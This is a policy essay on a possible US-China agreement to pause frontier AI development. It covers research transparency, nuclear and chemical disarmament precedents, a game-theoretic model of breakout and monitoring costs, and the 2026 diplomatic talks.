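The transparency plan compares full publication with three alternatives and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. It describes these estimates as very rough guesses by people who are not security experts.

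| Option | Who sees the research | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; others see edited reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody needs to | No new methods to leak |

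Even full publication leaks only two-thirds of a leader's new methods, because some progress comes from very large collections of training data that the leader doesn't release. Filtered transparency leaks nearly half, mostly because researchers go home knowing the methods. If these guesses are about right, a leader that admits foreign auditors but refuses to publish protects only another fifth of its new methods. To keep most of them, it would have to confine its scientists, and outsiders would then have little idea what was going on inside.

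The leader would therefore lose less by publishing than it seems, compared with the other ways of continuing research under joint control. But these percentages leave out how fast the methods spread. Methods might take a year to reach a rival through departing researchers but would take only a day through publication, which could erase a lead of six to nine months.

### Objections to opening everything

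Plan A lists opposition from leading companies and much of the American government among its drawbacks. It also raises the concern that companies would avoid safety research that might embarrass them, since they could not hide the results. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, however, whom TheZvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says he loves the plan's push for wider sharing, though he disagrees with parts of the plan.

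Séb Krier, another critic, who worked for the British government in 2018, calls the proposal "forced IP diffusion". In the comments on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reader who mostly accepts the rest of the plan doubts that companies or states would tolerate this proposal. The reader expects governments to give up algorithms, like chips, only in return for something. Larsen replied that full transparency is not essential to Plan A and that looser forms of transparency would also fit.

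Others question how much outsiders would learn from research without the weights. One reader would rather have a model's weights than its code and data, because researchers have more tools for examining weights. Another thinks the weights will matter more as companies do more training by trial and error, whose effects are hard to predict from the code. One author conceded that outsiders could not fully audit most of the training data without help from AI.

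The most serious danger is that the methods would reach people outside the agreement. The reader who raised the advantage of being first also warned that new techniques might make models whose weights are already public much more dangerous, and nobody can recall those models. The paper accepts that methods would probably leak to secret projects. Its main answer is to slow the discovery of new ones, so the safety of publication depends on the limits on research that go with it.

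This favours opening the research in stages. Governments can admit auditors first and publish later, once they have checked that limits on research are working and have found most of the hidden chips. If they publish first and the agreement fails in its first year, the leader cannot take the research back. The drawback of waiting is that the public would have less say when the early rules are written, which is when Cotra and Plan A most want outside scrutiny.

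How much the leader has to disclose also depends on whether research continues. According to the transparency plan, a ban on large-scale AI research would require only declarations of compute and physical inspections, not access to anyone's algorithms. If the United States continued training models under joint supervision, its methods would be much harder to keep secret.

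## What the leader keeps and how long its lead lasts

A state that has agreed to disarm may want to keep a reserve in case a rival has hidden something. Suppose two countries have each declared that they have no missiles left, but one has hidden 20. It can now threaten the other without fear of retaliation. If each had openly kept 100, hiding 20 more would give the cheater 120 against 100, an advantage hardly worth the risk. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals*, Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, told senior officials in the early 1960s that a 15% difference in the number of missiles no longer seemed very significant. That is true only while both sides still have many missiles.

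The obvious drawback of a reserve is that somebody stays armed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and France each proposed a reserve small enough for other states to tolerate.

### A few missiles until the end

In the disarmament talks of 1962, the first stage of the American plan would have cut the means of delivering nuclear weapons by 30%, while the first stage of the Soviet plan would have eliminated them. That autumn the Soviet Union changed its plan to let the countries concerned each keep a limited number of missiles until the second stage, when all nuclear weapons would be eliminated. A supporter of the offer told the UN General Assembly First Committee that the United States had several thousand delivery vehicles, so a 30% cut would scarcely affect its ability to attack. He complained that the Western powers had played down the Soviet concession in their objections.

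On 19 September 1963 the Soviet Union went further and accepted that each great power might keep an agreed number of missiles until the end of the third and last stage. India and Indonesia welcomed this, according to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which was negotiating the treaty in Geneva. New Zealand's delegate thought it could lead to "a fundamental appraisal of the assumptions" behind the talks.

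Critics called the reserve a "nuclear umbrella" and argued that it would prolong the danger of nuclear war until every other weapon was gone. In another debate of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a defender of the proposal accused the British delegate, Sir Paul Mason, of distorting it to fit the Western position. Mason had listed seven points on which he thought the two sides agreed.

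The two sides disagreed more about how quickly each would cut its forces to the reserve than about whether to have one. With a reserve of 25 missiles, the Soviet Union could have kept all of the long-range force that American intelligence estimated it had in 1961, while the United States would have given up nearly everything in the first stage. An equal reserve protects both sides against hidden weapons, but it also ends the leader's advantage as soon as it takes effect. An equal allowance of AI chips would end the American lead in compute in the same way.

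### France's security stocks

France had the opposite worry in the 1980s, when governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it was not one of the two large holders. Under one proposal for the ten-year destruction period, each state would destroy at least a ninth of its original stock every year. Bernauer (1990) explains the French objection in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*. After five such cuts, a country with 1,800 tonnes would have 800 left, perhaps too little to matter in a war, while a country with 40,000 tonnes would still have almost 18,000.

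In June 1987 the French ambassador, Pierre Morel, presented the Conference on Disarmament with a solution based on France's *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance among all the parties* (1987). Any member could hold a "security stock" of 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes, the same amount for everyone, containing only munitions filled with one family of nerve agents. It could keep this stock until the end of the eighth year and would destroy it in the last two years. It could also keep one factory, under permanent international control, to replace defective munitions.

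Morel preferred not to publish the locations, because a rival might attack them in a crisis. Each state would list up to five locations in a sealed envelope, which inspectors would open only if another member demanded an inspection.

Morel also expected trouble with the timetable. If destruction stalled halfway, one or two states would still have large stocks and the others would be defenceless. He said that without security stocks, the convention would amount to "the disarmament of disarmed countries".

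Pakistan's ambassador spoke next and said he was dismayed, arguing that secret stockpiles would defeat the purpose of the ban and deepen suspicion. In February 1988 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Petrovsky, told the Conference on Disarmament that the French plan would spread chemical weapons and bring the arms race under the convention's protection. He proposed instead that states destroy their existing stocks and factories in an agreed order and keep them under international guard until then.

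In the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1988), Morel replied that he would not accept a treaty that began by giving one country "a virtual chemical monopoly" in Europe. He argued that levelling out the stocks near the end would not help during the early years and would do nothing about states that stayed outside the convention until the eighth year.

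This was a fair description of the problem, but the French remedy had a serious flaw. That autumn President Mitterrand told the UN General Assembly that France had no chemical weapons. France would therefore have had to build a security stock before it could keep one, and any other member could have built one too. The Soviet missile offer, by contrast, would only have let states keep weapons they already had. In the same speech, Mitterrand promised that France would give up producing chemical weapons once the convention came into force. According to Bernauer, France withdrew the plan because of the hostile reaction.

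The United States then proposed a reserve of its own. In September 1989 President Bush offered to destroy 98% of the American stock within eight years of the treaty taking effect, provided the Soviet Union joined, and the last 2% once every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Two percent of the 28,000 tonnes that the United States later declared would have been 560 tonnes. The Soviet Union seemed to accept everything except the condition on the last 2%. Nobody had defined which states were "able", so the United States could have kept its reserve for as long as it considered any state outside the treaty able to make chemical weapons. The final convention allowed no such reserve.

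### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A country that leads in AI can also treat its lead as a reserve. If it stops development and a rival secretly continues, the leader is safe as long as it notices and restarts before the rival catches up. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out how long catching up takes.

Suppose the leader halts when it is ahead by a gap *G*. Each month the laggard closes a fixed amount *a* through its own research and a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap by copying the leader. The gap therefore shrinks at the rate *a* + *δG*, which slows over time because there is less left to copy.

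To find when the gap reaches zero, add the constant *a*/*δ* to it. The sum shrinks by the same proportion *δ* all the time, like a radioactive material. It starts at *G* + *a*/*δ* and has to fall to *a*/*δ*, which means shrinking by a factor of 1 + *δG*/*a*. Dividing the logarithm of that factor by the rate gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

*u* is the laggard's rate of progress from copying divided by its rate of progress from its own work, both measured when the leader stopped. If *u* is 4, the laggard was getting four-fifths of its progress from the leader.

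Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The laggard is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both figures hold only if *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* is about 13% a month. If the gap starts at 100, it falls to 31 in the first six months, and the laggard needs another six months to close the rest. A laggard that did all its own research at the same starting speed would have caught up in six months.

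Analysts disagree about how much of China's progress depends on American models. The formula shows why the answer matters so much, but it does not provide the answer, because the share of progress that comes from copying is calculated from the 12-month figure, which is a judgement. With the same 12 months, copying would account for 94% of the laggard's progress if the lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight.

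A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the full version of the model, in which research speeds up as chips and models improve, the leader stays ahead permanently if it puts about 0.9% of its compute into making models more capable. However, the laggard ends up so close behind that the leader would have no time to react. Keeping enough of a lead to have that time requires far more research.

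### More chips, less time

If both countries pause, neither improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same, but companies keep buying chips to serve their customers. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year.

A laggard that breaks the agreement after a year can therefore do its own research twice as fast as on the first day, even though comparing only the two countries' best models would show no change. Doubling *a* in the formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. A breakout after two years quadruples *a* and cuts the time to about 5.1 months. Gan's fuller simulation, which also lets research accelerate during the breakout, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

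The leader's response window is the time its rival needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. As the window shrinks, inspectors must detect violations sooner, which costs more. Whether the agreement survives depends on how much both governments are willing to pay, which Gan analyzes with a small game-theoretic model.

In the game, surviving is worth 1 to each country and controlling advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out and the other fails to respond. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90% if both pause, 80% if one advances and 60% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

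| What happens | Payoff to a country | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 |
| It breaks out and the other never responds | 3.2 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 |
| It keeps waiting while the other breaks out | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do even better by cheating successfully. A country that catches the other cheating will restart its own programme, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6.

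Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a violation, and *w* the response window in months. A party that cheats goes undetected for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*). Its payoff is 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if it is caught, compared with 2.5 for honesty. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if e^(−*mw*) × 2.2 is no more than 1.5, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

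Monitoring also has a price, which Gan sets at 27 × *m* for each country. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to deter cheating and cheap enough to be worth buying:

0.383 / *w* ≤ *m* ≤ 1.5 / 27

This requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Laggard's catch-up time (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | What is left of the 1.5 gain |
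|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, but the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, though the burden on each country would outweigh the pause's value to it.

Halving the price of monitoring shortens the necessary window to 3.45 months and keeps the agreement going until month 31.8. By then, a planned three-year pause would have too little time left for a cheat to catch up. Doubling the price lengthens the necessary window to 13.79 months, which is more than the leader has on the first day, so the countries never sign. Research into cheaper inspection could therefore determine whether the countries reach an agreement.

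Under these conditions, cheating is not worth the risk, but it could still succeed. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout would expose it in time in only 32% of cases. Even if both countries spent the entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout would still succeed about half the time. A government as cautious as Truman's would not accept this risk.

### Rivals that are closer together

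In the main example, the laggard's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's, which is what a country would achieve with 1.7% of the leader's compute. It keeps up by copying the leader, so it slows down sharply when the leader stops. Gan also tries laggards that are still six months behind but do more of their own research.

| Laggard's own research, relative to the leader's | Share of the leader's compute this implies | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which an agreement holds |
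|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.7% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 50% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 100% | 4.4 | Never |

China fits the middle of this table better than the top. Estimates that the United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China put China at 11% to 14% of the American total. If China uses its chips about as well as American companies do, and for the same purposes, the agreement would last between three and eight months. It would last longer if the American lead were nearer nine months than six, or if monitoring were cheaper. But the headline figure of 18.9 months is probably too high for an American-Chinese agreement.

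Two countries with equally good models face a different problem, because whichever one cheats is ahead from the first day. An agreement between them is possible only if a small lead is not enough to win. If a country needs six months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement never starts at Gan's baseline price. If it needs 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4. If it must get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, which takes 18 months in the model, the agreement holds until month 22.8.

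### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and acknowledges having no evidence for the values assigned to survival and control. The date when the agreement ends is sensitive to these payoffs. If the leader has a 55% chance of winning a race instead of 50%, the laggard gains less from cooperating and the agreement ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9. This is a problem for the model because a real leader would presumably expect a better than even chance of winning.

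The assumed danger of a race matters even more. The game assumes that a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, but the scenario behind the rest of the model assumes 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather let a cheating laggard win than race against it, and a laggard that knows this has nothing to fear from being caught. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous and a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately.

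A laggard that catches up may still not win. In one simulation, the laggard breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The laggard overtakes the leader's frozen models, but then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the laggard can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

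The main example also assumes that the laggard always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. This is hard to justify, because the leader's chips multiply during the pause too. If the leader would need 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage at the start of the pause, it could make the same progress in about seven months after a year's pause. The laggard's fear of the leader then ends the agreement first, at month 12.4. A laggard reading the model would probably start with this version.

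The agreement has a deadline only because compute is assumed to grow. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would end at month 10.9. If compute did not grow, the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause, and an agreement that worked at the start would keep working. By comparison, doubling the time AI takes to reach its most advanced stage moves the end of the agreement only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

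Gan's measure of the burden of monitoring leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. As a rough illustration, suppose that admitting inspectors harms each country by 0.5, a third of what it gains from the pause. Each will then accept a monitoring burden of only 1.0 instead of 1.5, and the necessary window rises from 6.89 months to 0.383 × 27 / 1.0, or about 10.3 months. The laggard's catch-up time falls below this length just before month 6.

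The figure of 0.5 is invented, like the other payoffs, but a harm of only about 0.64 would prevent the agreement from starting. The illustration may also understate the harm, since it keeps the harm constant while the amount of inspection rises every month. Halving the cost of monitoring would more than make up for a harm of 0.5, and the agreement would still hold after two years. Inexpensive tools that confirm compliance without revealing anything else would reduce both the harm and the cost of monitoring.

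### What is safe to keep

The leader can safely keep idle chips if inspectors have sealed them. In the main example, the leader loses the agreement at month 14.8 instead of 18.9 if it needs one month to restart, and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

The laggard may still worry that the leader could restart its data centres just as quickly to cheat. But a violation gains the leader time only while it stays secret, and the laggard would know on the first day if the leader restarted a sealed, inspected data centre. The French plan applied the same idea by putting the remaining factory under permanent international control. Idle chips in buildings that inspectors cannot enter offer no such assurance, and the laggard would be right to treat them as preparation for a breakout.

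Keeping methods unpublished also lengthens the leader's response window. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate at which the laggard copies the leader raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the laggard's own research by a quarter raises it only to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity only to 13.3. If publication doubled the rate of copying, the simple formula would put the catch-up time at about 8.2 months, the same loss as a year of growing compute. This strengthens the case for publishing research late in the agreement.

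The laggard has more reason to worry about secrecy, because it cannot tell whether the leader has an unused discovery that would make a breakout much faster. The model does not include this risk. A ban on new research during the pause would limit the danger, but it would not remove discoveries the leader had already made.

Both countries can keep doing safety research, which in the model does not speed up a breakout. If the agreement also requires the laggard to match the leader's safety work, a joint pause becomes less dangerous and more valuable, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. Inspectors would have to check that the safety work was not secretly making AI systems more capable, and some research improves both safety and capability.

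A growing stock of chips is the worst thing to leave in national hands, even if every chip is declared and doing permitted work, because each new chip shortens the warning the other side would get. The two governments could limit new chips, which are easier to track than old ones. Companies that want more chips to serve their customers would dislike the limit. They might accept it more readily if they could still replace old chips, but newer chips are faster, so the limit would have to apply to total computing power rather than the number of chips.

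## What would persuade states that are behind to join

A state that is behind will want something in return for accepting inspection and a limit on new chips while the leader is still ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the largest attempt so far to make such a bargain. About 190 states have joined since it opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons renounced them at once, in exchange for a promise from the nuclear-armed members to negotiate disarmament, with no date set.

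### The Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons when it joins and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In Article VI, all members promise to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article has no deadline, and nobody has the job of judging whether a member is negotiating in good faith.

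In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, states without them gained a claim under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology. Their neighbours would also be inspected, which for many was probably worth more than anything the nuclear powers offered. They could leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests. Because Italy and some other American allies objected to an indefinite commitment, the treaty would run for only 25 years at first, after which the members would decide whether to extend it.

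Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lost little by joining, since they had no bomb programme and no realistic prospect of one. Industrial countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, were harder to persuade. Those two did not ratify until 1975 and 1976, even though both already had American nuclear protection. The promise of disarmament made the treaty easier to defend at home, but it is hard to find a country that gave up a serious weapons programme because of that promise. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive.

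India had better reasons than most states to refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had beaten it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and the treaty's cut-off date put China, but not India, in the privileged group of nuclear states. Indian diplomats had argued since 1965 that the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states should balance, but the treaty asked non-nuclear states to give up the bomb in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. In 1967 an Indian envoy sought a guarantee against Chinese attack in Moscow and Washington but did not get a firm one. The UN Security Council passed a resolution in 1968 on helping victims of nuclear attack, but any permanent member could veto the help.

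India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power after more tests in 1998. Supplier countries gradually cut off most nuclear trade with it, then exempted it in 2008 at American urging. India therefore kept its bombs and still got much of the civilian trade that other states had renounced the bomb to obtain. A government thinking of staying out of an AI agreement would notice this.

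Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set no deadline for disarmament, and its record is poor. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the treaty came into force, about 70,000 in 1986, and roughly 12,000 now. The cuts came after relations between Washington and Moscow improved, largely under separate agreements with numerical limits and deadlines, so Article VI explains little of the reduction.

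States without nuclear weapons had their best chance to obtain a date for disarmament in 1995, when the first 25 years of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ran out. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, alongside a programme that included finishing a treaty against nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and it has never come into force. Because the 1995 extension was indefinite, states without nuclear weapons could no longer withhold an extension in response.

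### What an AI leader could offer

An inducement is worth less to a state that is behind if the leader can withdraw it later or if the leader's legislature will not approve it. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make many smaller promises alone, but the next president can cancel them. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits.

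| Offer | Can the leader withdraw it? | Would Congress accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of hosted models and rented compute | Yes, almost at once | Probably for allies, much less likely for China |
| A share in decisions | Only by breaking the agreement | Reluctantly, if the United States can block decisions |
| Relief from chip export controls | Future sales only | The president can grant it alone, but Congress can forbid it by law |
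| Permission to catch up to a ceiling | Not once the laggard has caught up | Possibly, if American companies can keep what they have |
| A pledge not to attack declared sites | Yes, without warning | Probably needs no vote |
| A promise to defend another country | Yes, at some cost to the leader's reputation | A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate |
| Dated cuts by the leader | Yes for sealed chips, no for scrapped ones | Unlikely without proof that the other side is complying |

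The offers a president can make most easily also tend to be the easiest to withdraw. Access to American models is the clearest example, because a company can cut off a foreign government at any time. This access is also worth less when anyone can download open models, which nobody can take back. If open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, as Epoch AI found for early 2026, an outsider with enough chips gains only about four months of progress from American access. Scher and colleagues would offer hesitant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For a country with few chips, the infrastructure is probably the more valuable part of that offer, especially if the chips are on its own soil.

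China may want relief from chip controls less than Americans assume, though such relief seems the obvious thing to offer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as seeing "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip as Chinese companies tried to build their own. The H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. Beijing may have stopped caring about American chips, or Chinese companies may not want to depend on second-best chips that Washington could cut off. In the second case, better chips on firmer terms would still interest them. A leading state cannot recall chips it has delivered, though they fall behind newer ones within a few years.

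The leading state could offer states that are behind a share in decisions without giving up any hardware. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council with the United States and China as its first members. With only two members, neither could outvote the other, so China would not risk being outvoted as the Soviet Union did on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. However, the two could deadlock, and Congress would dislike letting a foreign government block decisions about American companies. A share in a joint laboratory would raise the same objection more strongly.

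### A ceiling above the laggard's head

Equal percentage cuts leave a state that is behind just as far behind in proportion. An agreement could instead set a ceiling and let that state grow until it reaches it. Suppose state A has 700,000 chips, state B has 100,000, and B can double its stock every year.

| Rule | A may have | B may have | A's eventual advantage | Time B needs to reach its limit |
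|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze | 700,000 | 100,000 | 7 to 1 | None |
| Both cut by half | 350,000 | 50,000 | 7 to 1 | None |
| Unequal ceilings | 500,000 | 300,000 | 5 to 3 | 19 months |
| Common ceiling at half of A's stock | 350,000 | 350,000 | None | 22 months |
| Common ceiling at A's present stock | 700,000 | 700,000 | None | 34 months |

The last rule would be the easiest to defend in Congress because no American company would have to switch anything off. But it would eventually end the American lead, while unequal ceilings would preserve part of that lead and require a cut of less than a third. Ending the lead also shortens the time A has to respond to a breakout, and A cannot regain that time once B has caught up.

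In the Washington naval treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of three tonnes of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain were each allowed. It agreed partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, so a smaller fleet was enough to defend Japan. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A state that is behind may therefore accept a lower limit for a while if the states ahead also give up the means of exploiting their advantage.

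The same treaty shows that a leading state's legislature will sometimes approve large cuts. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 large warships, some old and some still under construction. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 1. But many in Congress had not wanted to pay to finish the ships under construction, whereas American data centres earn money and their owners would fight to keep them running.

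### Promises not to attack

A state that is behind and has few data centres may worry more about giving a rival a list of targets than about its share of the world's chips. India and Pakistan dealt with a similar fear by agreeing in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, through several armed crises. Nobody inspects the sites, so either list may be incomplete, but the exchanges show that hostile states can disclose locations if disclosure also brings protection.

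An AI leader would give up almost nothing by making such a pledge unless it wanted to keep sabotage as an option. Scher and colleagues want to keep that option for some purposes, since their enforcement measures include disrupting superintelligence development if necessary. The agreement would therefore have to define which sites it protected, such as those a state had declared and opened to inspectors.

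Larger guarantees are less reliable. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory and received assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia broke its assurances in 2014, and the United States and Britain had not promised to fight. A middle power that gives up its AI programme in exchange for American protection would want something closer to an alliance treaty, which the US Senate would have to approve.

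### What China asks for

In frontier AI, China is behind the United States and ahead of nearly everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counted China among the leading nuclear states, although it did not join until 1992. An AI agreement that let existing developers keep their frontier models would also put China among the leaders, and only other states would be asked to renounce anything. China would count as behind only in an agreement that also limited the two leading countries.

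Chinese President Xi Jinping set out his country's official position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring and early warning to keep AI "always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others, which is presumably aimed partly at American chip controls. He wanted open-source development, a larger role for the United Nations, and help for poorer countries. None of his four main points would allow foreign inspectors into data centres or limit the size of training runs.

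The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), the conference's closing document, published in Beijing Review, called for urgent action on the "uneven distribution of resources and unfair distribution of power". Read as a negotiating position, this is closer to a ceiling that lets states that are behind keep growing than to a freeze, which would preserve the distribution the statement criticises.

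China's main institutional proposal is now a real organisation. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to set up the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). By then there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. Ratification came less than four months after the signing, and an American president could rarely promise a partner Senate approval that quickly.

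The organisation is better understood as a way to attract other states that are behind, and is a poor candidate for arms control as it stands. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body to which six of the founding members belong, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, or roughly eight a year for each of about 130 countries if shared equally.

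China's published models are a much bigger attraction. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. China cannot take back weights it has published, whereas the United States can withdraw access to models hosted there. An agreement that stopped both countries from publishing weights would therefore deprive China of one of its best means of winning influence, and Beijing would want compensation.

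Chinese officials have also raised doubts about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint. If the worry is sincere, binding American rules for American laboratories would give China a reason to join without giving it any chips. Singer thinks both governments want to be able to manage a crisis that crosses borders, which is some reason to take the worry seriously.

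### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two governments had held no such talks since May 2024, and argues that practical cooperation should go on alongside competition. The 2024 meeting, in Geneva, went badly partly because of who attended. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings also lists China's access to American models and the link to chip controls among the questions the new dialogue must address. Both are possible inducements, but neither government has publicly offered to trade them for inspection.

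At their September summit in Washington, the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. This difference is harmless, but in 2008 North Korea and the United States disagreed about what they had agreed on taking samples.

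The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated that the technology must stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader understanding on guardrails, and that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military promise would work. It would be very hard to check, because an inspector cannot tell by examining a missile whether a human decided to launch it.

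The November promise does not require either country to disclose or give up any chips. An incident channel involves some disclosure, but only after something has gone wrong, and each government will choose what to report. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, define thresholds and act on what they learn. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

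### Middle powers

States with neither American nor Chinese laboratories need different inducements, and they differ widely. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make machines, chips or memory that the whole industry depends on. Tracking new chips requires their active help, so they can ask for a real share in decisions. Most other countries have little to give up at present. Their membership matters mainly to stop anyone from moving a forbidden data centre to their territory.

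Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow once the United States and China lead, encouraged by benefits and, where those fail, pressured by economic sanctions. They would keep the council small because an agreement with few parties is easier to change. That is efficient, but it repeats what India objected to in the 1960s, since other states would have to accept limits written by the two countries with the most to gain from them. Nothing would require the council to expand later.

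Middle powers have begun to ask for more control over AI. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant computing companies. In September AI was a main subject at the opening of the UN General Assembly. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, describes the week. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". On the same day 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and Presidents Macron of France and Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls. Trump rejected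 any international scheme to govern AI.

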